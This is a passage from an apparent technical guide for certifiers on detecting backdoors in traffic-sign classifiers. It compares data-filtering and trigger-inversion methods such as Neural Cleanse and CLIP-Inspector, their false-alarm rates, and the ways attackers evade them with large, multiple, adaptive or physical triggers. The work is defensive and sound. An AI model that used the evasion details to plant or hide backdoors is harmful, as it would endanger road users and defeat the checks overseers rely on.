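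Spectral signatures did well on the BadNets trigger largely because they flagged so many images. Under WaNet, they were barely better than flagging half the images at random. *PiDAn* (2022) found a much lower detection rate on GTSRB, where spectral signatures removed less than 30% of the tampered images. The two experiments used different attacks and settings, so a certifier should not expect either rate to hold for her own data.

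In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) used photographed objects such as sunglasses and bandanas as triggers for face recognition, and neither older method performed as expected.

Throwing out suspicious images can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) compared defences on GTSRB, where a network trained normally reaches about 98% accuracy. The earlier defences reduced accuracy by up to 7%, and each failed to stop at least one attack.

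### Wrongly removed images and wrongly rejected models

The false-alarm figures in the GTSRB table, like those of runtime filters, apply to individual images and cannot be used as false-alarm rates for verdicts on models. A developer who wants cleaner training data may accept losing 7% of the good images.

However, if a certifier rejected a model whenever the method flagged any training image, using spectral signatures would mean rejecting every clean model, because the method always removes a fixed share of each class. Using activation clustering would also have meant rejecting the clean model in all three GTSRB runs. It flagged 7.1% of images on average, and the standard deviation of 1.1 points is too small for any run to have had no flags.

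Judging whole classes can also produce many false alarms. *PiDAn* reports that when the threshold for activation clustering was low enough to flag more than half of the tampered classes, it also flagged about half of the clean ones. If errors in different classes were independent, a certifier testing a clean model with 43 classes could allow a false-alarm rate of only about 0.12% per class to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

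*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) includes clean controls, so readers can work out verdicts on whole models. Tamang trained five networks on CIFAR-10 at each level of tampering. His version of activation clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. The ROC-AUC in the last column measures how well the method separates individual images, not whole models.

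| Share of all images tampered | Tampered share of target class | Networks with any flagged image | Tampered images caught by clustering | ROC-AUC of spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2 of 5 | – | – |
| 1% | 9% | 5 of 5 | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 5 of 5 | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.545 |

In the two clean runs with false alarms, the method flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. Five runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because two false alarms in five runs are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. On chest X-rays, clustering flagged nothing in any of the five clean runs.

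Both methods failed in the last row, even though it had the most tampered images to find and the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. They probably failed because of the number of false labels in the target class. The class started with 5,000 images and received another 5,000, so neither cluster was below the 35% limit. The spectral score also works poorly with an even split, because the class average then lies halfway between the clean and tampered images. Both groups are equally far from the average, and squaring the distance removes the difference in direction.

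Much simpler checks would have caught this attack. Counting the images in each class would have shown that one class had doubled in size, and relabelling 29 randomly chosen images would have had a 95% chance of exposing a false label. A certifier who uses the statistical methods should therefore do these simple checks as well.

### Uneven classes and newer detectors

Real driving data contain far more of some signs than of others. Lin and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 one common class and nine rare ones, and relabelled triggered images from the rare classes as the common class. Activation clustering caught 56.1% of the images with a BadNets trigger when the common class was twice as large as the others, and 39.2% when it was 100 times as large. Over the same range, the detection rate fell from 55.6% to 29.7% for spectral signatures, and from 75.1% to zero for confusion training. Lin and colleagues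 were promoting a rival method and did not retune the others for uneven classes, so a careful user might get better results from them. Still, confusion training's good results on GTSRB do not hold everywhere.

Their own method, RPP, examines one image at a time. It adds random noise to the image several times and averages the largest change in any class probability. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so a small change is suspicious. The researchers set the threshold using $n$ trusted clean images and prove that the method flags a clean image with probability at most $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$. With their settings, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $n = 100$, the limit is about 6%.

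RPP caught 96.7% of the BadNets images at the milder imbalance and all of them at the stronger one. But across ten attacks at the stronger imbalance, it wrongly flagged 3.4% to 24.9% of clean images, mostly well above the limit. The proof of the limit assumes that the trusted images resemble the clean training images. The rates may exceed the limit because the network has already learned the training images, which may make its predictions on them more stable. Even if a 6% limit held, it would allow about 2,350 false flags in a clean set the size of GTSRB.

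RPP and confusion training both need trusted images that are free of tampering. Han and colleagues cite tests of five defences of this kind, and all five failed when less than 1% of the trusted set had been tampered with.

*FLARE* (2024) clusters activations from all hidden layers instead of just the last one, and reports good results against 22 attacks. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* trains a second network to recognise tampered GTSRB images. This detector was over 99% accurate, but half of the test images were tampered and it had trained on the same kind of attack. If 0.1% of GTSRB were tampered, an error rate of 0.9% would produce about 350 false flags for 39 tampered images.

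### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for labels that conflict with a network's predictions. The network must not have trained on the image it is judging, so the user divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every image has a prediction. For each class $j$, the method then averages the probability that the network gives to $j$ on the set $X_j$ of images with that label:

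$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

An image with a different label becomes a suspect if its probability for class $j$ reaches $t_j$, the average probability for that class among images labelled $j$. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, only the most probable one counts. For example, if images labelled "stop" get an average probability of 0.90 for that class, an image labelled "speed limit" with a probability of 0.95 for "stop" is probably mislabelled. Using a separate threshold for each class avoids flagging too many images for classes on which the network is overconfident.

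Recent tests, neither of them on a traffic-sign data set, show that confident learning misses many errors and raises many false alarms. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), human reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of 40,000 scanned pages. Confident learning with default settings found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page where the prediction differed from the label found between 23.5% and 38.4% of them, depending on the network. *Wake Vision* (2024) used confident learning on photographs, and people then checked the flagged images. Only 81 of the 632 images flagged in the validation set had a wrong label.

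The method can also miss a backdoor. If 100 stickered stop signs are labeled "speed limit", the network trains on about 80 of them each time before it makes predictions on the other 20. It learns the trigger from the 80 and predicts "speed limit" for most of the 20. These predictions match the false labels, so the method finds no conflict. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* reports that tampered images often have a low loss early in training, which means that the network quickly learns to agree with their labels.

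Confident learning is therefore better suited to finding accidental errors and false labels without a trigger. To find triggered images, the certifier could make the predictions with a network trained on her own photographs. That network would not have learned the trigger and would probably still classify most stickered stop signs correctly, so their false labels would conflict with its predictions.

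### When the labels are correct or the data are not the real ones

Checking labels doesn't reveal tampered images that are correctly labeled, and inspecting the images helps little. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images.

A vendor can hand over a clean substitute for the real training data, along with valid hashes for the substitute. If the certifier trains a network on the substitute and gets different weights, this proves little, because two training runs on the same data can also produce different weights. It would be safer for a trusted laboratory to train the network on the audited files and for the manufacturer to install that network in the car. If the manufacturer refuses, the certifier has to rely on tests that need only the finished model.

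## Reconstructing hidden triggers: Neural Cleanse on traffic signs

A certifier who has a finished network and some clean photographs, but no training data, can use trigger inversion to search for a hidden trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues published the best-known version in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) and tried it on several networks, including a traffic-sign classifier. Later trigger-inversion tests build on their method.

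### The search for the smallest mask

Making an untampered network classify every kind of sign as "speed limit" takes a large change to the images, because the change has to override the features of stop signs, yield signs and all the rest. If a backdoor makes the network classify any image with a 16-pixel sticker as "speed limit", the smallest change with this effect covers at most 16 pixels. The backdoor's target class should therefore need a much smaller change than the other classes.

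Neural Cleanse describes a trigger by a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position $(i,j)$, and the pattern has a colour for each position. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{ijc} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ijc} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ijc},$$

where $c$ is the colour channel. The pixel keeps its old colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. Values in between blend the two. For a yellow Post-it, the mask is 1 inside a square and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern is yellow.

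For each class $t$, the program then looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 \quad \text{over a set of clean images } x.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network assigns the altered images to class $t$. The L1 norm $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of all the mask values, which for an opaque sticker is the number of pixels it covers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much mask size counts relative to the success rate, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to class $t$. The network's weights $\Theta$ stay fixed, but the program needs access to them to compute the gradients it uses to adjust the mask and pattern.

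The program repeats the search for every class, so a GTSRB classifier needs 43 searches. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on a single graphics card. At that speed, 43 classes would take about ten minutes. A larger network with 2,622 classes can take up to 17 days. The researchers cut the time for the 1,283-class network from 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours by running every search briefly, then completing only the most promising ones and a random sample for comparison.

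### From mask sizes to a verdict

The searches produce one mask size $s_t$ per class, and the certifier needs a rule for when a mask is suspiciously small. An average would be a poor reference point because the outlier itself would distort it. Neural Cleanse uses medians instead. Let $M$ be the median mask size. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances $|s_t - M|$, and the anomaly index of class $t$ is

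$$A_t = \frac{|s_t - M|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. An unusually large mask isn't suspicious, since it only means that other images need a large change before the model assigns them to that class.

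Here is an invented network with seven classes:

| Class | Mask size in pixels | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 16 | 63 | 4.72 |
| Priority road | 70 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Yield | 76 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Road works | 79 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Stop | 84 | 5 | 0.37 |
| No entry | 90 | 11 | 0.82 |
| Roundabout | 95 | 16 | 1.20 |

The median size is 79. The distances from the median, in order, are 0, 3, 5, 9, 11, 16 and 63, so the MAD is 9 and the denominator is about 13.3. "Speed limit" has an index of $63/13.3 \approx 4.7$, so the network fails. With the other sizes unchanged, it would have failed for any speed-limit mask below about 52 pixels. If the smallest mask for that class had been 60 pixels, the index would have been 1.4 and the network would have passed.

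The rule needs a reasonable number of classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) includes a proof that the index is always 0.67 with only two classes. The median then lies halfway between the two sizes, so both distances from it equal the MAD. A network that only separates stop signs from everything else would therefore pass even if it had a backdoor.

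### The traffic-sign experiment

For the GTSRB experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small network with six convolutional layers on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, about 1.6% of the image. They tampered with 10% of the training data and chose the target class at random. The network assigned 97.4% of triggered images to the target class. The backdoor barely reduced accuracy on images without the trigger, which was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a clean network.

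Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored network an anomaly index above 3 and the clean one an index below 2, and it flagged only the backdoor's target class. The researchers found the same separation for handwritten digits and four face-recognition networks, although on two of the face networks they also flagged some classes that the backdoor did not target, 23 in one case. They repeated the tests using half of the test images instead of the training images and reached the same conclusions. A certifier can therefore use her own photographs if the manufacturer withholds the training set.

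The reconstructed trigger on GTSRB was close to the original. It lay in the same corner and had a mask size of 14.71 pixels, compared with 16 for the original, but many of its pixels were not white. Both triggers also strongly activated the same internal units. The 1% of units most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the original.

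Neural Cleanse reconstructed triggers much less accurately for two face-recognition networks from another research group. That group's attack designs a trigger to excite particular internal units, then retrains the network to respond to it. Neural Cleanse flagged both networks, but the reconstructed masks were in the wrong place and only about one-sixth and one-eleventh the size of the originals. A certifier could therefore print a reconstructed trigger, stick it on a sign and show that it fools the network, but could not assume that the attacker's sticker looks the same.

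The main comparison included only one backdoored and one clean traffic-sign network, too few to estimate error rates. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) used the same threshold of 2 and reports false alarms on 6 of 10 clean GTSRB networks of a different design.

Wang and colleagues also used the reconstructed trigger to repair the network. They added it to clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the network on these images for one more pass. On GTSRB this reduced the attack success rate from 97.4% to 0.1%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. A manufacturer whose network failed the test could try this before resubmitting it. The certifier would have to run all the tests again, because the repaired network has different weights.

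### Triggers that break the assumption

Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker uses one small trigger that works on every source class. Wang and colleagues also tested it against attacks that break these assumptions, mostly on GTSRB.

**Larger triggers.** Neural Cleanse enlarged the white square step by step to 16 by 16 pixels. Beyond 14 by 14, or 19% of the image, the mask for the target class was no longer unusually small and the index fell below 2. The limit depends on how large the masks for the innocent classes are. It was about 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the face network with 1,283 classes, where those masks were larger. A sticker that covers a fifth of the picture is conspicuous on a road sign, so the failure to detect large triggers may matter less in traffic than elsewhere.

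Image-wide changes can be almost invisible and still have a large mask. Blending 10% of a pattern into every pixel of a GTSRB image gives a mask size of $0.1 \times 1{,}024 \approx 102$, more than six times that of the white square. A warp doesn't fit the formula because it shifts pixels instead of recolouring them, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it on every image.

In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue that faint triggers of this kind are fragile on real signs, because the camera's distance and angle change how the trigger looks and the lighting can wipe it out. They consider patches the greater risk in the physical world, which would make Neural Cleanse's assumption more reasonable for vehicles than for image classifiers in general. However, they say that existing defences struggle when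 patches vary in size and number, as they would on a road.

Neural Cleanse requires a reconstructed trigger to succeed on more than 99% of all images. A trigger that works on only one source class, such as a sticker that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, falls far short of that rate. The search therefore produces a larger mask, like the one it would find in a clean network.

The remedy is to search every pair of source and target classes separately, using only images from the source class. This takes $43 \times 42 = 1{,}806$ searches instead of 43, or a little over seven hours at 14.6 seconds each. A certifier could reasonably do that for a small network. Wang and colleagues successfully tried the method on a single pair of handwritten digits.

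**Several target classes.** An attacker can plant separate backdoors for many classes, so that small masks are no longer outliers. In the seven-class example, suppose "road works" and "yield" are also targets, with mask sizes of 18 and 20. The median falls from 79 to 70 and the MAD rises from 9 to 25. The index for "speed limit" is now only 1.46, so a network with three backdoors passes the test.

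On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. But every target class still had a smaller mask than any untargeted class, and the reconstructed triggers still looked like the real ones. A certifier who looks at the masks as well as the anomaly index would have a good chance of noticing the backdoors.

**Several triggers for one class.** The researchers also planted nine white squares in different positions as triggers for the same target class. One run of Neural Cleanse found only one of them, which is enough to reject the classifier. But a repair based on that trigger leaves others working, and it took three rounds of detection and repair to bring each trigger's success rate below 5%.

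Even a small sticker that works on every class can escape detection in a deep network. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* reports a test of Neural Cleanse on four large designs, with one clean and one backdoored GTSRB network of each. Neural Cleanse flagged both networks for two designs (VGG19 and ResNet101) and passed both for the two deepest, so it never distinguished a backdoored network from its clean counterpart. In deeper networks, the reconstructed triggers looked less like the planted trigger and more like the target class. One pair per design is too few to estimate error rates reliably, but the result casts doubt on how far the method's success on a small eight-layer network carries over to the networks in a car.

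### Real objects as triggers

All of these triggers were digital. Wenger and colleagues tested physical ones by photographing ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs indoors and outdoors, 535 of them without a trigger. They then fine-tuned existing face-recognition networks to recognise the ten people. In the main tests, a quarter of the training images showed the trigger and carried a false label.

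Six of the objects worked well, but the earrings did not. The researchers traced this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, an area that has little influence on the networks' output. The success rate also fell from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for a bandana when they were off the face. The backdoors with the six successful objects mostly still worked when images were blurred, compressed or noisy, effects that a vehicle camera would also produce.

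Wenger and colleagues tested four defences against these six backdoors, training a network for each of the ten possible target people. Neural Cleanse tests whole networks, so its column shows the share of backdoored networks it flagged. The last three columns show the share of images containing the trigger that each of the other defences detected.

| Trigger | Attack success rate (VGG16) | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
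|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100% | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 98% | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 98% | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Neural Cleanse detected about 17% of the backdoored networks on average across the six trigger objects. Trigger size can't fully explain this result, because the tattoos were about as small as the earrings and Neural Cleanse missed every network with a tattoo trigger. Wenger and colleagues think all four defences rely on triggered images producing different internal behaviour from clean ones. With real objects, the activations for triggered and clean images overlapped heavily, perhaps because the networks had already learned features that resemble those objects.

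The other defences did no better. Retraining the network without the images that spectral signatures flagged reduced the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Activation clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images.

These percentages were measured on faces and may not hold for traffic signs. The study's closest experiment to traffic signs used a yellow smiley sticker on ordinary objects in nine classes. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time once 10% of the training data had been tampered with, but the researchers did not report running the defences on it. A certifier would benefit from a similar study with stickers on real signs.

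The attacks also required tampering with 15% to 25% of the training set for faces. If 25% of the set had been tampered with, a certifier with access to it could relabel 11 random images and have a 95% chance of finding a false label. Checking the training labels would therefore have been an easy way to find the physical triggers that Neural Cleanse failed to detect.

### Changing what the search looks for

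Later researchers still reconstructed triggers but tried to focus the search on real backdoors. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), also from 2019, varies the activation of one internal unit at a time, holding the others in that layer fixed, to find units that push the output strongly towards one class. It then reconstructs a trigger for each of the ten most suspicious units and flags the network if any of these triggers works on more than 88% of images.

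ABS depends on the backdoor being concentrated in a few units. In the 2022 re-test, it missed backdoors planted with 11% or 1.5% of the training images on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10, although each backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. The researchers also built backdoors by slightly changing all the weights of a clean network. ABS gave the clean and backdoored versions almost the same score, for example 0.09 and 0.10 on one GTSRB design.

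The search can also succeed without finding a backdoor. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" looks like an actual airplane. The paper's alternative, Calibrated Trigger Inversion, looks for a pattern that causes errors in the original network but not in a repaired copy, and scores the network by the difference. A picture of an airplane should cause errors in both, but a planted trigger should work only on the original if the repair removed the backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) deals with the same confusion between a trigger and a class's own features.

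### CLIP-Inspector

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, April 2026) describes a test that comes closer to a certifier's situation. It assumes that a company has paid a service provider to adapt an image classifier and then sends the result to a third-party security firm. The firm has the network's weights, a list of classes to check and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which need not relate to the task. It has no training data or examples of the trigger.

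The classifiers are versions of CLIP, a model that compares a picture with short phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the class whose phrase matches best. The provider leaves CLIP's large image and text components unchanged and trains only a small additional network, which adjusts the phrases to suit each image. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in this small network, where tests of the large components won't find it.

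CLIP-Inspector limits the strength of a trigger instead of its area. It searches for a change $\delta$ that can affect every pixel but can move each colour value by no more than 4 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. If $l_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$, the program minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c} l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

over the set $D$ of unrelated images. This raises the score of the candidate class $c$ above that of its strongest competitor. The program makes only 32 adjustments per class, because a planted shortcut should show up quickly.

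The program then records how often the reconstructed trigger works and the average loss. A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low loss. The program converts each figure to the number of standard deviations above or below the average over all classes, then subtracts the loss figure from the success figure. It standardises the results again and flags the network if any class scores at least 2.

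Jindal and colleagues trained 50 networks on ten image collections. For each collection they made one clean network and four backdoored ones, each with a different attack.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **40 backdoored networks** | 38 | 2 |
| **10 clean networks** | 1 | 9 |

The detection rate was 95% and the false-alarm rate 10%. The false-alarm rate is based on only ten clean networks, so the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The ROC-AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for a newer inversion method, Pixel Backdoor. Scanning 50 classes took under an hour on a modern graphics card, while Neural Cleanse took six hours.

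The poor result for Neural Cleanse is little evidence of how it performs on stickers, because none of the four attacks used an ordinary opaque patch. Two changed the whole image by blending in a pattern or warping it, one invisibly changed about 3% of the pixels, and the fourth invisibly changed all of them. For the same reason, a certifier can't use the 95% detection rate to estimate how often CLIP-Inspector would detect a backdoor triggered by a Post-it on a stop sign. The researchers did test CLIP-Inspector on three networks with backdoors in CLIP's image component that were triggered by visible patterns, and it detected all three.

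Jindal and colleagues also tested CLIP-Inspector against an attacker who knows about the method. The attacker trains the network to respond only to the exact trigger and to answer correctly when the trigger is slightly different, so that an approximate reconstruction should fail. This reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%. They report that CLIP-Inspector still found 8 of the 10 backdoors. They counted one network as a miss because its reconstructed trigger worked less than half the time, at 31%. But the reconstructed trigger for another network, which they counted as detected, worked only 32% of the time, so applying the same rule to both would reduce the count to 7 of 10.

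All three errors in the main test were on datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as aircraft models and textures. Speed-limit signs differ by only a digit or two, but a normal GTSRB classifier distinguishes them with high accuracy, so it is unclear whether they would cause similar errors. Jindal and colleagues recommend using a few known clean and backdoored networks to set the threshold where possible, and having a person review any network the program flags.

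### Tests without a reconstructed trigger

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, put the time for Neural Cleanse at over eight days for a network with 250 classes. Their own program, DFBScanner, needs about a millisecond because it doesn't search for a trigger. It examines only the last layer, which computes the score for each class $k$ as

$$z_k = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$$

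from the features $f(x)$ that the earlier layers extract. Whenever training presents a triggered image with the false label $t$, it adjusts $w_t$ and $b_t$ to raise the target class's score. Many repetitions can leave these numbers unusually large. In some networks the average weight is abnormal, in others the constant $b_t$ or only the extreme weights, so DFBScanner combines several indicators and compares them with those of clean networks.

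On more than 5,000 backdoored networks with 20 types of trigger, Yu and colleagues report a detection rate of 97.17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. These figures are much better than those for any inversion method described here, and the sample is far larger. But Yu and colleagues tested their own networks and chose the indicators by checking which ones worked in different scenarios. An attacker who controls the training could also try to keep the last layer looking normal. And a certifier would find it harder to argue from an odd set of weights than from a reconstructed trigger, which she can demonstrate to the manufacturer. She could use DFBScanner to decide which networks to check with the slower search for triggers.

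Neither approach necessarily covers the network that finds the signs in the camera image before they reach the classifier. In such object detectors, one trigger can affect every object in the scene. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that existing backdoor detection methods, including trigger inversion, do not work reliably on these attacks. The paper's alternative, DistScan, runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among its raw predictions, before the software removes duplicates. A large deviation from the class frequencies in the training data is suspicious. On two collections of everyday photographs, DistScan's average accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than the best existing method's. A certifier would need reliable figures for the training-data class frequencies, which in practice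 have to come from the manufacturer.

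## Why clean models fail the test

Neural Cleanse rejects a network if any class has an anomaly index above 2, meaning that the trigger reconstructed for that class is unusually small. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, this rule rejected 6 of 10 clean traffic-sign networks. All ten were MobileNets, a compact design for phones and other small devices, trained on untampered GTSRB images, and their average accuracy was 97.6%. With only ten networks, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and a manufacturer would object even to 26%.

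### One test per class

A threshold of 2 sounds strict, because only about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. But Neural Cleanse computes an index for every class, and a single small mask is enough to reject the network. If the mask sizes of a clean network are independent and follow a normal distribution, a network with $K$ classes fails with probability

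$$1-(1-0.0228)^K.$$

The chance that a clean network fails the test is about 21% with 10 classes and about 63% with the 43 classes of GTSRB, so the number of classes alone could explain why six of ten clean networks failed.

These assumptions are idealised. A mask can't be smaller than zero, so the highest index a small mask can reach is the median size divided by $1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}$. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, no small mask can have an index above 2, and the network passes even if it has a backdoor. The invented network with three backdoors had a median of 70 and a MAD of 25, so even a one-pixel trigger would have had an index of only 1.86. Mask sizes are probably not independent either. If a network is easy to mislead in general, all its masks will be small and none will stand out.

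The formula fails for the face-recognition network with 1,283 classes. It predicts about 29 suspicious classes in a clean network of that size, but Wang and colleagues measured an index below 2.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* allows a better comparison. The researchers trained ten clean networks on each of three image sets and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each network with default settings.

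| Image set | Classes | Average accuracy | False alarms predicted by the formula | False alarms measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.6% | 21% | 28% |
| TinyImageNet (everyday objects, 40 classes used) | 40 | 66.5% | 60% | 90% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 95.3% | 63% | 38% |

TinyImageNet and GTSRB have almost the same number of classes here, yet their false-alarm rates are 90% and 38%. The images and the quality of the network must therefore matter as well as the number of classes.

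### What a higher threshold costs

A certifier who wants to reject no more than 5% of clean 43-class networks can allow a false-alarm rate of only about 0.12% per class, as with activation clustering. Under the same idealised assumptions, achieving that rate requires raising the threshold from 2 to 3.04.

A higher threshold also misses more backdoors. As an invented example, suppose the target class's index averages 3.5 across many backdoored networks, with a standard deviation of 1.

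| Threshold | Clean networks rejected | Backdoored networks whose target class exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 63% | 93% |
| 2.81 | 10% | 75% |
| 3.04 | 5% | 68% |
| 3.50 | 1% | 50% |

The 93% in the top row overstates how well the test detects backdoors. At that threshold, a backdoored network also has a good chance of failing because of one of the 42 classes the backdoor does not target, so a certifier should check that the test identified the right class before counting the failure as a detection.

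The certifier can train a set of clean reference models, record the highest index of each and choose a threshold that only an acceptable share of them exceed, instead of relying on a normal distribution. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* used ten clean and ten ordinary backdoored networks of each design and capped false alarms at 10%, which allows one of the ten clean networks to fail. It did the same for Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which trains a program to tell clean from backdoored networks on 2,048 examples of each.

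| GTSRB network | Neural Cleanse: ROC-AUC | Neural Cleanse: detection rate | MNTD: ROC-AUC | MNTD: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.83 | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 78% |
| MobileNet | 0.84 | 70% | 0.81 | 68% |

For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor despite the cap, so a suitable threshold solved the problem. For MobileNet, it missed three of ten backdoors. All these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold on the same clean networks they used to measure false alarms. With only ten clean networks, the threshold also depends heavily on the one or two highest scores.

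The reference models have to resemble the network under test. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* also includes clean GTSRB networks trained for later compression, a common step that shrinks a network to fit a small computer. These networks had much lower MNTD scores than ordinary clean ones. For ResNet-18, an ordinary clean network scored higher than one trained for compression in at least 91% of comparisons. Neural Cleanse scores showed a similar shift. A threshold set on ordinary networks could therefore be too high for a network trained for compression, and the certifier could miss a backdoor.

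She therefore needs the manufacturer's network design and training procedure, as well as images she trusts. If somebody has tampered with the manufacturer's data and she trains the reference models on it, every reference model will contain the backdoor and the threshold will rise to accommodate it.

### Classes that stand out without a trigger

A class can have a small mask because the network recognises it from a distinctive feature. The German priority-road sign is a yellow diamond, and no other sign in GTSRB looks very similar. If a network has learned that a yellow diamond means "priority road", adding a small yellow diamond to a stop sign may change its classification. The search for "priority road" would then produce a much smaller mask than the search for a less distinctive sign, even though nobody planted a backdoor.

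*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* points out that a non-target class can also hide a real backdoor if its score is as extreme as the target class's, because the target class is then no longer an outlier.

Clean models can also fail because some signs look alike. Turning "30" into "80" takes only a few pixels, because the two signs differ by part of one digit. This has a limited effect on the standard search, since the same mask also has to work on stop signs and yield signs. It matters much more if the certifier searches every pair of source and target classes to find triggers that work on only one kind of sign, because the pair "30" to "80" will have a small mask in any network. Searching all 1,806 pairs also gives more chances for false alarms. By the idealised calculation, a clean network would produce about 41 at a threshold of 2, and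 the threshold would have to be about 4 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

Misclassification has a similar effect. If a network already mistakes many images of one class for another, the search needs to change the answer only for the rest, many of which may be borderline. This may be one reason for the 90% false-alarm rate on TinyImageNet, where the networks misclassified a third of ordinary test images. A certifier can easily check for this by counting which classes the network confuses on clean photographs. If most of the errors are images mistaken for the suspicious class, misclassification is a likely explanation for the alarm.

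### Natural backdoors

Sometimes the search finds a pattern in a clean network that works as well as a planted trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for such natural backdoors in 56 networks from public sources, 40 of them image classifiers. For each of 20 known types of planted backdoor, they searched for patterns of the same form and counted only those no larger than the planted kind.

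Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. Neural Cleanse found 24 of them. In one widely used image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made the model assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same class. The planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best natural patches worked on 88% of images on average. But warping patterns like those of the WaNet attack worked on only 31.5% of images, and Tao and colleagues conclude that this type of backdoor does not occur naturally.

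The researchers think the training data is the most likely reason clean models fail the test. They built four triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on five networks of other designs trained on the same images. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers suspect that all the networks had learned the same accidental regularities in the pictures.

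In TrojAI, research teams built detectors, and NIST tested them on clean and backdoored models in successive rounds. Reese and colleagues describe a study of the false alarms. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. In most of the first 12 test rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In Round 11, which used traffic signs, only 1 of the 108 clean models was flagged this often. This may be partly because the teams had tuned their detectors to the kind of patch used in that round.

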